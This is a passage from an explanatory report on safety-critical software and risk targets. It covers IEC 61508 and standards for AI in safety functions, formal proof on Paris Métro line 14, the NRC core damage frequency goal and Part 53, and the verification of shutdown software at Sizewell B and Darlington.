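The IEC has since moved toward Ladkin's position on formal methods. In August 2024 it published a separate specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2, on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. IEC (2024) describes it as particularly aimed at software developed from a formal specification of the safety requirements. The third edition of Part 3 refers to this document and clarifies the requirements on formal methods at every stage, according to IEC (2026). The new edition also separates the level that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that its software has achieved, which should make the two harder to confuse when reading a certificate.

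Voting on the third edition of Part 3 closed on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition still applies.

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence, but the entry in Part 3 covers only AI for "fault correction", with no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer could in principle use a "not recommended" technique and justify it. This would be difficult for reasons that Lundteigen bases on the properties that software should have under the standard. Developers specify a trained system mainly through its training data, so there is no exact specification to check it against. Reviewers cannot read it as they read ordinary code, its workings are not simple or transparent, and it may behave unexpectedly if the training data were incomplete.

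The new edition will do little to change this. It has an annex on "data driven systems", but the headings in the draft from IEC (2025) concern products that customers configure by setting parameters, rather than machine learning.

Other documents are being developed to cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, helping engineers design one, and controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects. Technical reports contain no requirements, but a three-part successor, TS 22440, is to add them, along with guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026.

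Conventional protection of AI-controlled equipment fits the existing standard best. If an AI program controls the filling of the tank, the shut-off function can still consist of two sensors and a valve, with a calculated probability of failure. Nobody has to certify the program to any level. But the calculation depends on how often the program would let the tank overfill. If it would do so every week instead of once a year, a shut-off function that fails on one demand in 200 will allow a spill about every four years. This arrangement also requires that a simple device can recognize the danger and that a safe state exists, as it does for a tank.

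### Proof instead of unit tests: Paris Métro line 14

Railways have gone furthest in replacing tests with proofs. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Software controls how far each train may go, when it must brake and when its doors may open. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software for the operator, RATP, using the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial invented.

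In B, engineers first write an abstract specification, which consists of variables, operations that change them, and an invariant (a condition that must always hold). They then refine it, which means rewriting it in steps, each closer to a program, and proving at every step that the new version does only what the previous one allowed.

Suppose an operation has to choose an empty track section for a waiting train. The specification has a set named free, and the operation may return any member of it, provided the set is not empty. It does not describe how to choose. The refined version replaces the set with an array e, in which e[i] is 1 if section i is free and 0 if it is not. The two versions are connected by a linking condition:

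e[i] = 1 if and only if i ∈ free

The refined operation searches the array from the start and returns the first i for which e[i] = 1. The engineers have to prove that the specification could have returned the same i, which is true because e[i] = 1 implies that i is in free. They also have to prove that the search always finds such an i, which follows because free is not empty. Every other operation that changes the array must preserve the linking condition.

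In general, if the linking condition holds before a step of the refined version, the specification must allow a matching step after which the condition holds again. A tool generates these statements, called proof obligations, from the text of the two versions. The last refinement uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages, and another tool translates it into code, in this case Ada.

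*Formal Methods in Industry* (Abrial, 2006) reports that engineers wrote the line 14 software in 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The prover handled about 92% of the 27,800 proof obligations automatically, and engineers guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so in about seven person-months. Matra did no unit tests on this software, but it still tested the complete functions, the integrated system and the trains on the track.

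Those tests found no errors in the proved software. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reported that the software was still at version 1.0 after nine years of service and that nobody had found a bug. They worked for a company that sells B tools and services, but an operator would have had trouble hiding a software replacement on such a prominent line.

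Even this record falls far short of confirming a SIL 4 failure rate. If twenty trains each ran 6,000 hours a year for nine years, they would have run about 1.1 million hours in total. By Ladkin's formula, this supports a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 range. Confirming the upper end of SIL 4 would take almost 300 times as many hours.

The proofs dealt with design errors. They started from a formal specification that engineers had written from requirements in ordinary language, and stopped at the translation into Ada. To guard against random hardware failures, Matra ran the software on a coded processor, which attaches a check code to each piece of data so that an error produces an invalid code.

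The method required less work in later projects. For the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, which opened in 2007, engineers produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Only 3.3% of the obligations needed human guidance, which took less than five person-months. Siemens, which took over Matra's railway business, also used B for the Canarsie line in New York and for the conversion of Paris line 1 to driverless trains.

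### How the railway standards accept proof

Line 14 opened before the European railway standards took their present form. EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling systems and sets a tolerable hazard rate for each function. The ranges match the hourly ones in IEC 61508, so a function at SIL 4 may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times per hour. As in IEC 61508, engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures and address design errors by applying the measures listed for the function's SIL.

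EN 50128 contained those measures for software. Its 2011 edition listed formal proof as a verification technique, recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. In IEC 61508, formal proof is highly recommended only at SIL 4. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, bringing signalling and on-board software under one standard and keeping the approach of graded tables. Neither standard makes proof compulsory or identifies a particular test that a proof can replace. The developer proposes a combination of techniques and explains any departure from the tables, and an independent assessor decides whether the combination is good enough.

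This leaves a railway developer free to do what Matra did, but with no assurance in advance that the assessor will agree. In Paris, Matra was helped by the fact that its customer, RATP, understood the method. RATP had already used formal proof in the 1980s to check SACEM, a speed-control system for the RER A commuter line, and had its own specialists in software safety.

Surveys of formal methods in industry suggest that developers often used them because of regulators. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) examined twelve projects and classed four as regulatory, meaning that the developers had to satisfy an outside authority. These four included SACEM and the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. The survey is old, and because it covered only projects that had used formal methods, it cannot show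 how often authorities rejected a proof or how many developers never offered one because they expected it to be rejected.

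## Nuclear plants: core damage frequency as a safety goal

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fuel remains radioactive. If the plant cannot remove that heat, the fuel may melt within hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set a goal that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This goal covers anything that could damage the core, including operator mistakes and earthquakes, whereas the aviation limit applies to one failure condition and a safety integrity level to one safety function. No NRC rule makes meeting the goal a condition for a license.

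### How the NRC arrived at 10⁻⁴

In the 1950s, nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, required designers to plan for certain severe accidents. It also relied on defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one can fail without harm to the public. The NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, says that officials did not estimate how much risk remained.

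In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer suggested a numerical criterion that linked the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released. American regulatory staff proposed in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once per million reactor-years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts established by law, proposed the same figure in 1976. The committee defined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

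The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, introduced a method for calculating such figures. It estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Outside reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

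Two inquiries into the accident told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted plants to be. In October 1980 the advisory committee proposed trial numbers, including a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, because of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it added a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release of radioactive material.

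The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, reached 10⁻⁴ by different reasoning. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. With 300 reactors, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year gives one such accident every 33 years on average. Neither group derived the figure from a limit on deaths.

In 1983, the NRC began a two-year trial of an objective that plants should normally keep the frequency of large-scale core melts below 10⁻⁴. Two limits on the risk to people ranked above this objective, and the NRC told its staff not to use any of the goals in licensing during the trial. The staff instead compared the goals with past decisions and found general agreement, but noted that the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

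When the NRC issued its final policy statement in 1986, it kept the limits on risk to people and left out the one on core melt. The Commission instead promised to seek reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would occur at an American plant. Nobody can check a calculation against that promise, although it sounds stricter than 10⁻⁴. The advisory committee continued to ask for a number, and in 1990 the Commission accepted 10⁻⁴ as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on accident prevention. In 2000 the commissioners agreed to add it to the policy statement, but they rejected the revised text a year later. The 1986 statement still has no core damage figure, although the staff use one constantly.

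### From the risk of death to the frequency of core damage

The 1986 statement has two health objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits were:

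0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ prompt deaths per person per year

0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year

Nobody could observe whether a plant meets these limits. If 10,000 people lived near a plant that just met the second limit, the plant would cause on average one cancer death among them in 50 years. Over the same period, about a thousand of them would die of cancer from other causes.

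Calculating the risk is also difficult. Engineers have to estimate how often the core would be damaged, how much radioactive material would then escape, and how many people it would harm. The last estimate depends on the wind, the speed of evacuation and the effects of low doses. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, says that measuring the resulting deaths directly is close to infeasible, and doubts that the detailed analysis needed to show compliance would be worth a regulator's effort.

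The NRC therefore uses two stand-ins that take fewer steps to calculate, core damage frequency and large early release frequency. Large early release frequency is the rate of accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC's guideline for it is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

To connect the stand-ins to the health objectives, engineers multiply the frequency of an accident by the chance that it kills a given person nearby. At the guideline frequencies, the largest chances that still meet the objectives are:

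5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 5% for prompt death after a large early release

2 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 2% for fatal cancer after core damage

NRC staff used accident studies of the Surry plant in Virginia to estimate the actual chances at about 3% and 0.4%, so a plant that meets the guidelines also meets the objectives. By these estimates, core damage could happen five times as often as the goal allows before the cancer risk exceeded its limit. In 1997, the staff derived the release guideline from the health objective, but the core damage figure was already in use, and the staff's calculation only confirmed that it was strict enough.

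The 1986 statement had suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once per million reactor-years. This guideline was an earlier stand-in for the health objectives, but the statement did not define "large release". The staff worked on a definition for years before concluding in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission then let them stop work on it.

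Core damage frequency doesn't measure how much land an accident would contaminate. Radiation from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan caused no prompt deaths, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. NRC staff had already called contaminated land a major social effect of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, yet in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for land contamination because the tools for predicting it were weak. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore broader changes, but in 2013 the Commission decided only to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits.

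### A small event tree

Engineers calculate core damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They start with an event that disturbs the plant and trace each way the safeguards could work or fail.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 25 years, or 4 × 10⁻² times per year. Two diesel generators should start, and the chance that neither does is 2 × 10⁻³. A pump driven by the reactor's steam can still cool the core until the batteries for its controls run out, but the pump fails one time in twenty. If the pump works, the crew has several hours to restore electricity and fails one time in ten. If it doesn't, the crew has about an hour and fails half the time.

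| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Electricity restored in time | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Core safe | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fail | Works | No | Core damage | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fail | Fails | Yes | Core safe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fail | Fails | No | Core damage | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The frequency in each row is the frequency of the first event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. For the third row:

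4 × 10⁻² × 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.95 × 0.1 = 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The two core damage rows add up to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about once in 100,000 years. The engineers then repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires and other starting events, and add the results. In 1985 the advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of an objective. In this example, loss of outside power would just meet that limit.

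The probabilities for the branches usually come from fault trees, which break a system's failure down into failures of its parts. Unlike the FAA's calculation for aircraft, a PRA includes estimated probabilities of operator error. It also has to account for the reactor's shutdown system, even where that system depends on software.

As with the two hydraulic pumps, a common cause can invalidate the multiplication. Suppose a flood once in 10,000 years cuts off the outside power supply, disables the generators and batteries, and blocks the roads that repair crews need. It would almost always lead to core damage, adding about 10⁻⁴ per year to the core damage frequency. That is ten times the total from the tree above and as much as the goal allows for all causes combined. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the outside supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

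### What the number may decide

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, which cover matters such as design, testing and maintenance. If a new hazard is discovered, the agency can require more than the regulations do.

The 1986 statement says that the safety goals do not replace these regulations or excuse anyone from complying with them. It allows information from a PRA to be one factor in a licensing decision, but the goals are not to be the "sole basis" for one. In 1990 the Commission added that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It wanted the staff to use the goals to judge whether regulations were strict enough, not to make decisions about particular plants. The advisory committee had similarly recommended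 that inspectors check each plant against the regulations, and that the NRC check the regulations by estimating whether plants built under them met the goals as a group.

Core damage frequency also affects which improvements the NRC can impose on existing plants. If an improvement goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that it would substantially increase safety and be worth its cost. A reduction in core damage frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ is clearly substantial. Smaller reductions may also qualify, depending partly on how likely the containment is to fail after core damage.

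Since 1998, plant owners have been able to use the number in their own favor. Regulatory Guide 1.174, titled NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, tells an owner how to support a request to change the terms of a license. The owner might want to test equipment less often or keep a pump out of service longer for repairs. The NRC looks at how much the change would raise core damage frequency:

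| Increase per reactor-year | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers the request, unless there are signs that the plant's total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The NRC considers the request if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC normally refuses |

The limits for large early release frequency are ten times lower. Suppose the owner in the example tests the diesel generators less often, and the chance that both fail rises from 2 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻³. Core damage frequency from loss of outside power would then rise by a fifth, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The owner would have to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴.

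This is a form of certification credit, but the calculation is not enough by itself. The NRC also considers whether the plant keeps its layers of defense and sufficient safety margins, and how its performance will be monitored afterwards. Errors in the PRA matter less here than in a claim about the plant's total risk. If the analysts left out floods, their estimate of total risk may be ten times too low, but their estimate of the effect of testing the generators less often may still be roughly right.

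### The British targets

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets its main accident targets in terms of harm to people, and its current principles include no target for core damage. Each target has two levels. A new plant should at least meet the first, and inspectors generally stop asking for improvements once it meets the second.

| Measure | First level, per year | Second level, per year |
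|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person off the site, from accidents at the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Accident at the site that eventually kills 100 or more people | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The law requires the operator to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, regardless of the targets, so an operator that already meets the second level still has to make an improvement if it is cheap and useful.

For an individual, the second level is close to the American health objectives. The first level is a hundred times less strict. Britain also limits accidents that kill many people. The American objectives cover only the risk to an average person near the plant, so they are the same for a plant near a city as for one in a desert. In 1980, the American advisory committee had proposed a system closer to Britain's. It included two levels, as well as a cost test for further improvements and extra weight for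 accidents with many early deaths, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The NRC did not adopt the two levels or the extra weight.

The British targets in the table apply to a whole site, while American core damage frequency applies to one reactor. At a site with six reactors that each just met the American goal, core damage could therefore be about six times as frequent as at a site with one. If a single flood damaged several reactors, the release could also be larger than the one estimated for any one reactor.

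### Part 53 and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Most American reactor regulations assume a large plant cooled by ordinary water. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write an alternative that would work for any type of reactor. Early staff drafts would have made the two health objectives binding for the first time, so an applicant would in effect have needed a detailed PRA to get a license.

The Commission rejected this in March 2024. All four commissioners opposed making the objectives compulsory, according to White, who works for a group that promotes advanced reactors. Annie Caputo wanted to keep them only as a gauge of safety, and Christopher Hanson thought they might be needlessly inflexible as the only measure. Bradley Crowell pointed out that the older regulations need no overall number because their detailed requirements together provide the safety case. Rules with fewer such requirements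 would need some other measure of total risk, so the Commission asked for a "comprehensive" measure that applicants could propose themselves.

The resulting rule, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Applicants can choose it or the older regulations. Its section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR) requires measures of total risk that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety," but gives no number for that level.

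An applicant can propose the health objectives, core damage frequency or another measure. The NRC explains that core damage may have no useful meaning for some designs, such as reactors whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. The old figure may also be too strict for very small reactors. White notes that the NRC derived it for a plant producing 2,441 megawatts of heat, whereas some new designs would produce about 5 megawatts and contain far less radioactive material.

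The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that such a vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another commenter wanted a number for acceptable risk. The NRC replied that guidance would follow and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough." In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and took comments until September 21.

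Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. The NRC considers the criterion unnecessary because applicants must evaluate risk, provide layers of defense and monitor performance. This gives risk analysis more influence than it has in aviation, where the FAA does not accept a single failure that would be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

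Other changes follow from a May 2025 executive order that, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). It has also proposed removing the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," even when doses are already below the legal limits.

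The first major change to the reactor regulations under the order came in October 2026. Applicants can now use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must still identify differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits the advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC says this will help it meet the order's licensing deadlines and keep the committee's review independent.

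### The accident record

Five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Critics of PRA divide the accidents by the years and get a rate well above the American goal. The exact rate depends on what they count:

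| Accidents counted | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Five reactors worldwide | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | 5% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
| Five reactors plus three early cases of partial melting | 1 in 2,500 | 0.1% |
| United States only, severe damage | 1 in 5,000 | 39% |

In the early cases, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, only a small part of the fuel melted.

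The chances in the last column assume that accidents are independent, but the same tsunami led to all three at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident makes the record look compatible with 10⁻⁴, but all three cores melted, and a calculation for each reactor should have included the tsunami.

Defenders of the estimates reply that the older plants are not comparable with those the NRC now regulates. Chernobyl's reactor lacked a Western-style containment building, and its power could rise as its cooling water boiled away. Fermi 1 used liquid sodium as its coolant, and the reactors at Saint-Laurent used gas. After Three Mile Island, American plants improved their training, instruments and procedures. The NRC never applied its goal to Soviet or Japanese reactors, so their accidents cannot show that an American plant missed it.

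These are good reasons not to use the worldwide rate for a new American reactor. But Three Mile Island was an ordinary American plant, and its core melted less than four years after WASH-1400. People can also find a reason to exclude almost any accident once they know its cause. If they exclude each type of plant after it fails, the remaining record will always look better than the full one.

The American operating record is too short to show whether the core damage rate is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900 and one in 200,000 reactor-years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 94 reactors. According to the NRC history, estimated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for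 current ones. Confirming those estimates from operating experience would take at least ten times as long.

### Uncertainty and missing causes

The NRC compares its goals with the mean of the estimates, which gives some weight to bad possibilities. Suppose analysts think a plant's core damage frequency is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. The middle value is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. In its 1986 statement, the NRC also tells its staff to examine the range of uncertainty and the physical processes that contribute most to it, such as how a core melts and how well the containment withstands the pressure.

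A mean can reflect only the possibilities that analysts include. The NRC left sabotage out of the goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The advisory committee complained in 1987 that existing methods mainly assessed a plant's design, although safety also depends on how well people run it. The Commission agreed that this was a major uncertainty but could not quantify it as it could the others. The committee also warned of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" and advised the NRC to leave enough margin in its regulations for this.

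Commenters on Part 53 raised the same problem. One argued that nobody can verify very low accident frequencies from experience. The NRC replied that its accident categories came from a well-established method, which is true but does not make the frequencies easier to verify. Another quoted a National Academy of Engineering report arguing that new reactors will always produce unexpected accident scenarios. The NRC agreed and noted that applicants must search systematically for possible accidents.

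## Nuclear shutdown software: Sizewell B and Darlington

A reactor's risk calculation requires a failure probability for its shutdown system. Suppose a plant has one fault a year that calls for an automatic shutdown, and the system fails on one demand in a thousand. The reactor would fail to shut down about once in a thousand years. If each of those failures damaged the core, the plant's core damage frequency would be ten times the American goal.

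Aircraft manufacturers leave software out of their failure calculations and rely on development assurance instead. Nuclear engineers cannot do that if software decides when to shut down the reactor, because the calculation is supposed to cover the whole plant. Regulators in Britain and Canada faced this problem around 1990, and engineers in both countries eventually compared the finished code mathematically with its specification.

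### Sizewell B: one failure in a thousand demands

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerized primary protection system. The system has four channels and acts when two of them detect a fault. This guards against a broken processor or sensor, but not against a design error in the software, which is the same in all four. A hard-wired secondary system without computers can also shut the reactor down.

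The two systems together had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the usual split:

10⁻³ (primary) × 10⁻⁴ (secondary) = 10⁻⁷

The simpler system therefore had the stricter target. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, judged that a software-based safety system might be credited with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ if the evidence met every item on a demanding list. It did not think anyone could demonstrate 10⁻⁵, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use. The final safety case relied on the less demanding figure of 10⁻³ for the software.

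*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, explains how the inspectorate fitted software into the risk calculation. The inspectorate could not predict the software's failure probability from the design, and it considered no test method well enough proven to settle the figure. Analysts could still vary the assumed probability and see how much the plant's total risk changed. At Sizewell B, the total changed little over some range because the plant had other safeguards. The analysts could then find the lowest software reliability that the plant could tolerate. The target for the evidence had to be higher than this minimum, to leave a margin for doubt.

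### The evidence for Sizewell B

The inspectorate would not let the owner, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case. It wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing, according to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the record of Parliament. Nuclear Electric's assessment of the software took about as much effort as the supplier, Westinghouse, had put into developing it.

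The mathematical part used MALPAS, a tool that works out how a program's outputs depend on its inputs so that analysts can compare the result with the specification. In *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, Ward (1993) called the work retrospective because the analysts applied the tool to existing software. Analysts generally had to translate a program into a form that MALPAS could read, which took time and could introduce errors. The tool also had great difficulty with programs that do several things at once. Separately, engineers at Nuclear Electric worked to show that the program in the memory chips matched the source code, which addressed the risk of a faulty compiler.

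Testers ran the final version through 5,000 simulated demands, which would take 17 days of continuous running at about five minutes each. If 4,600 demands pass without a failure, testers can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻³, by the same reasoning as for aircraft. The tests used only one of the four channels, so they did not test the complete system, including the voting between channels.

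| Part of the claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The code matches its specification | MALPAS analysis and expert review |
| The primary system's software fails on at most one demand in 1,000 | Assessors' judgment, based on the development process, the analysis and the tests |
| The backup fails on at most one demand in 10,000 | Its simple, hard-wired design |
| Engineers may multiply the two probabilities | The difference between the two technologies |

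The number of tests matches the statistical formula, but the formula holds only if the test demands are realistic. Littlewood and colleagues report that the safety case assessors, including the regulator, agreed on 10⁻³ after considering all the evidence, not just the test results. Others wanted tests designed to represent real demands statistically, which would have supported the same figure with more confidence. The study group found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

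### What critics said

In July 1992, members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety worried that such complex software would contain undetected faults and that the backup did not cover every kind of reactor fault. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) adds that the inspectorate had asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the backup was inadequate.

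The British Computer Society followed with an open letter in January 1993. According to *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993), the society thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and it too wanted a better backup. Nuclear Electric replied that the safety case did not need the software to work perfectly. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate thought the letter raised no new safety issues.

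Nuclear Electric's reply was partly fair, because a claim of 10⁻³ allows for some errors. The concern about the backup was harder to dismiss. If a reactor fault triggered only the primary system, the chance of a failed shutdown would be 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁷. That might be acceptable for a fault expected once in 10,000 years, because shutdown would then fail once in ten million years, but not for a fault expected every year.

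The study group's own complaint was about cost. It called the exercise very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the assessors had accepted.

### Darlington: a mathematical inspection

The Darlington plant in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, which engineers designed differently to make shared errors less likely. Both rely on software, a first for a Canadian nuclear plant. According to Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, the code has 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal, about a fifth the length of Sizewell B's program.

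By the late 1980s, the software was finished and the plant was almost ready to start. The developers had tested it rigorously, but their requirements documents were not detailed enough. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never assessed a computerized safety system, so it asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the inspection he designed.

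The plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's designer first wrote a mathematically exact description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables. Suppose a system should signal a shutdown when the pressure reaches 100 units and cancel the signal only when it has dropped to 95, so that the signal does not flicker. The table would be:

| Measured pressure | Required signal |
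|---|---|
| 100 or more | Shut down |
| Above 95 but below 100 | Same as before |
| 95 or less | Do not shut down |

A reader can see that the three rows cover every pressure and do not overlap. One team of analysts then produced similar tables from the code. For each small part of the program, they wrote the outputs in terms of the inputs and earlier values, leaving out the intermediate steps.

A second team, which had not worked on the code tables, compared the two sets. If a programmer had written "more than 100" instead of "100 or more," the tables would differ at exactly 100, where the code would keep the previous signal. The analysts would have to decide whether this mattered, and it might not if the pressure was rising and would soon pass 100. The analysts then presented their results to the regulator at a meeting led by an independent consultant.

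The mathematical evidence from the inspection satisfied the regulator that the systems would work correctly and safely, and in 1990 the regulator granted a provisional license for a limited number of years. The delay was extremely costly because the rest of the plant was ready. The license prohibited any change to the shutdown software because a small change could affect distant parts of the program, and the regulator thought it could not judge the effect without repeating the whole inspection. It ordered Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

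### The redesign

Ontario Hydro and the designer made the next version easier to verify from the start. They wrote the requirements and the software design mainly as tables, then compared the design with the requirements and the code with the design. Each comparison was much smaller than the original comparison. The code also had to read all inputs, process them, and then set the outputs, in that order, because other arrangements can make the mathematics much harder.

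The engineers listed the changes they expected and confined each to a single module. They verified constants over a range of values. For example, if a proof covered any pressure limit from 90 to 110, changing the limit from 100 to 105 would not require a new proof.

The regulator followed the development of the method, so it no longer had to inspect everything. It chose a "slice" of the finished software that the developers could not predict and followed it through the documents and code. Wassyng and colleagues, who contributed to the method, think such an audit is enough if the regulator already trusts the people and the process. The audit is good at catching developers who skip steps, but less good at finding a rare error. If five of fifty slices contained an error, an auditor who picked one slice at random would miss all five 90% of the time.

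### British practice today

ONR now organizes the evidence for safety software into two "legs." The first, production excellence, covers how the supplier specified, developed and tested the system. In the second, independent confidence-building, people outside the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods and tools. Stronger evidence for one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound. If the independent checks find many errors, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the checks.

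For the most important systems, ONR wants analysts to translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, possibly by mathematical proof. It also suggests running the complete system on site for about a year before the reactor starts, so the operator still has to test the system even with a proof.

ONR limits the failure probability that an operator may claim, according to the importance of the system:

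| Class of system | Usual claim | Lowest claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The lowest failure probability an operator can claim for any single computer-based system is 10⁻⁴. To claim it, the operator needs the development techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 4, although that level nominally extends down to 10⁻⁵. An operator has to justify the software even when claiming only that the system fails less often than about three times in ten. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who multiply several small claims. For three ordinary control programs, each credited with stopping nine accidents in ten, ONR normally limits the combined credit to a tenfold reduction in risk, rather than the thousandfold reduction that multiplication would give.

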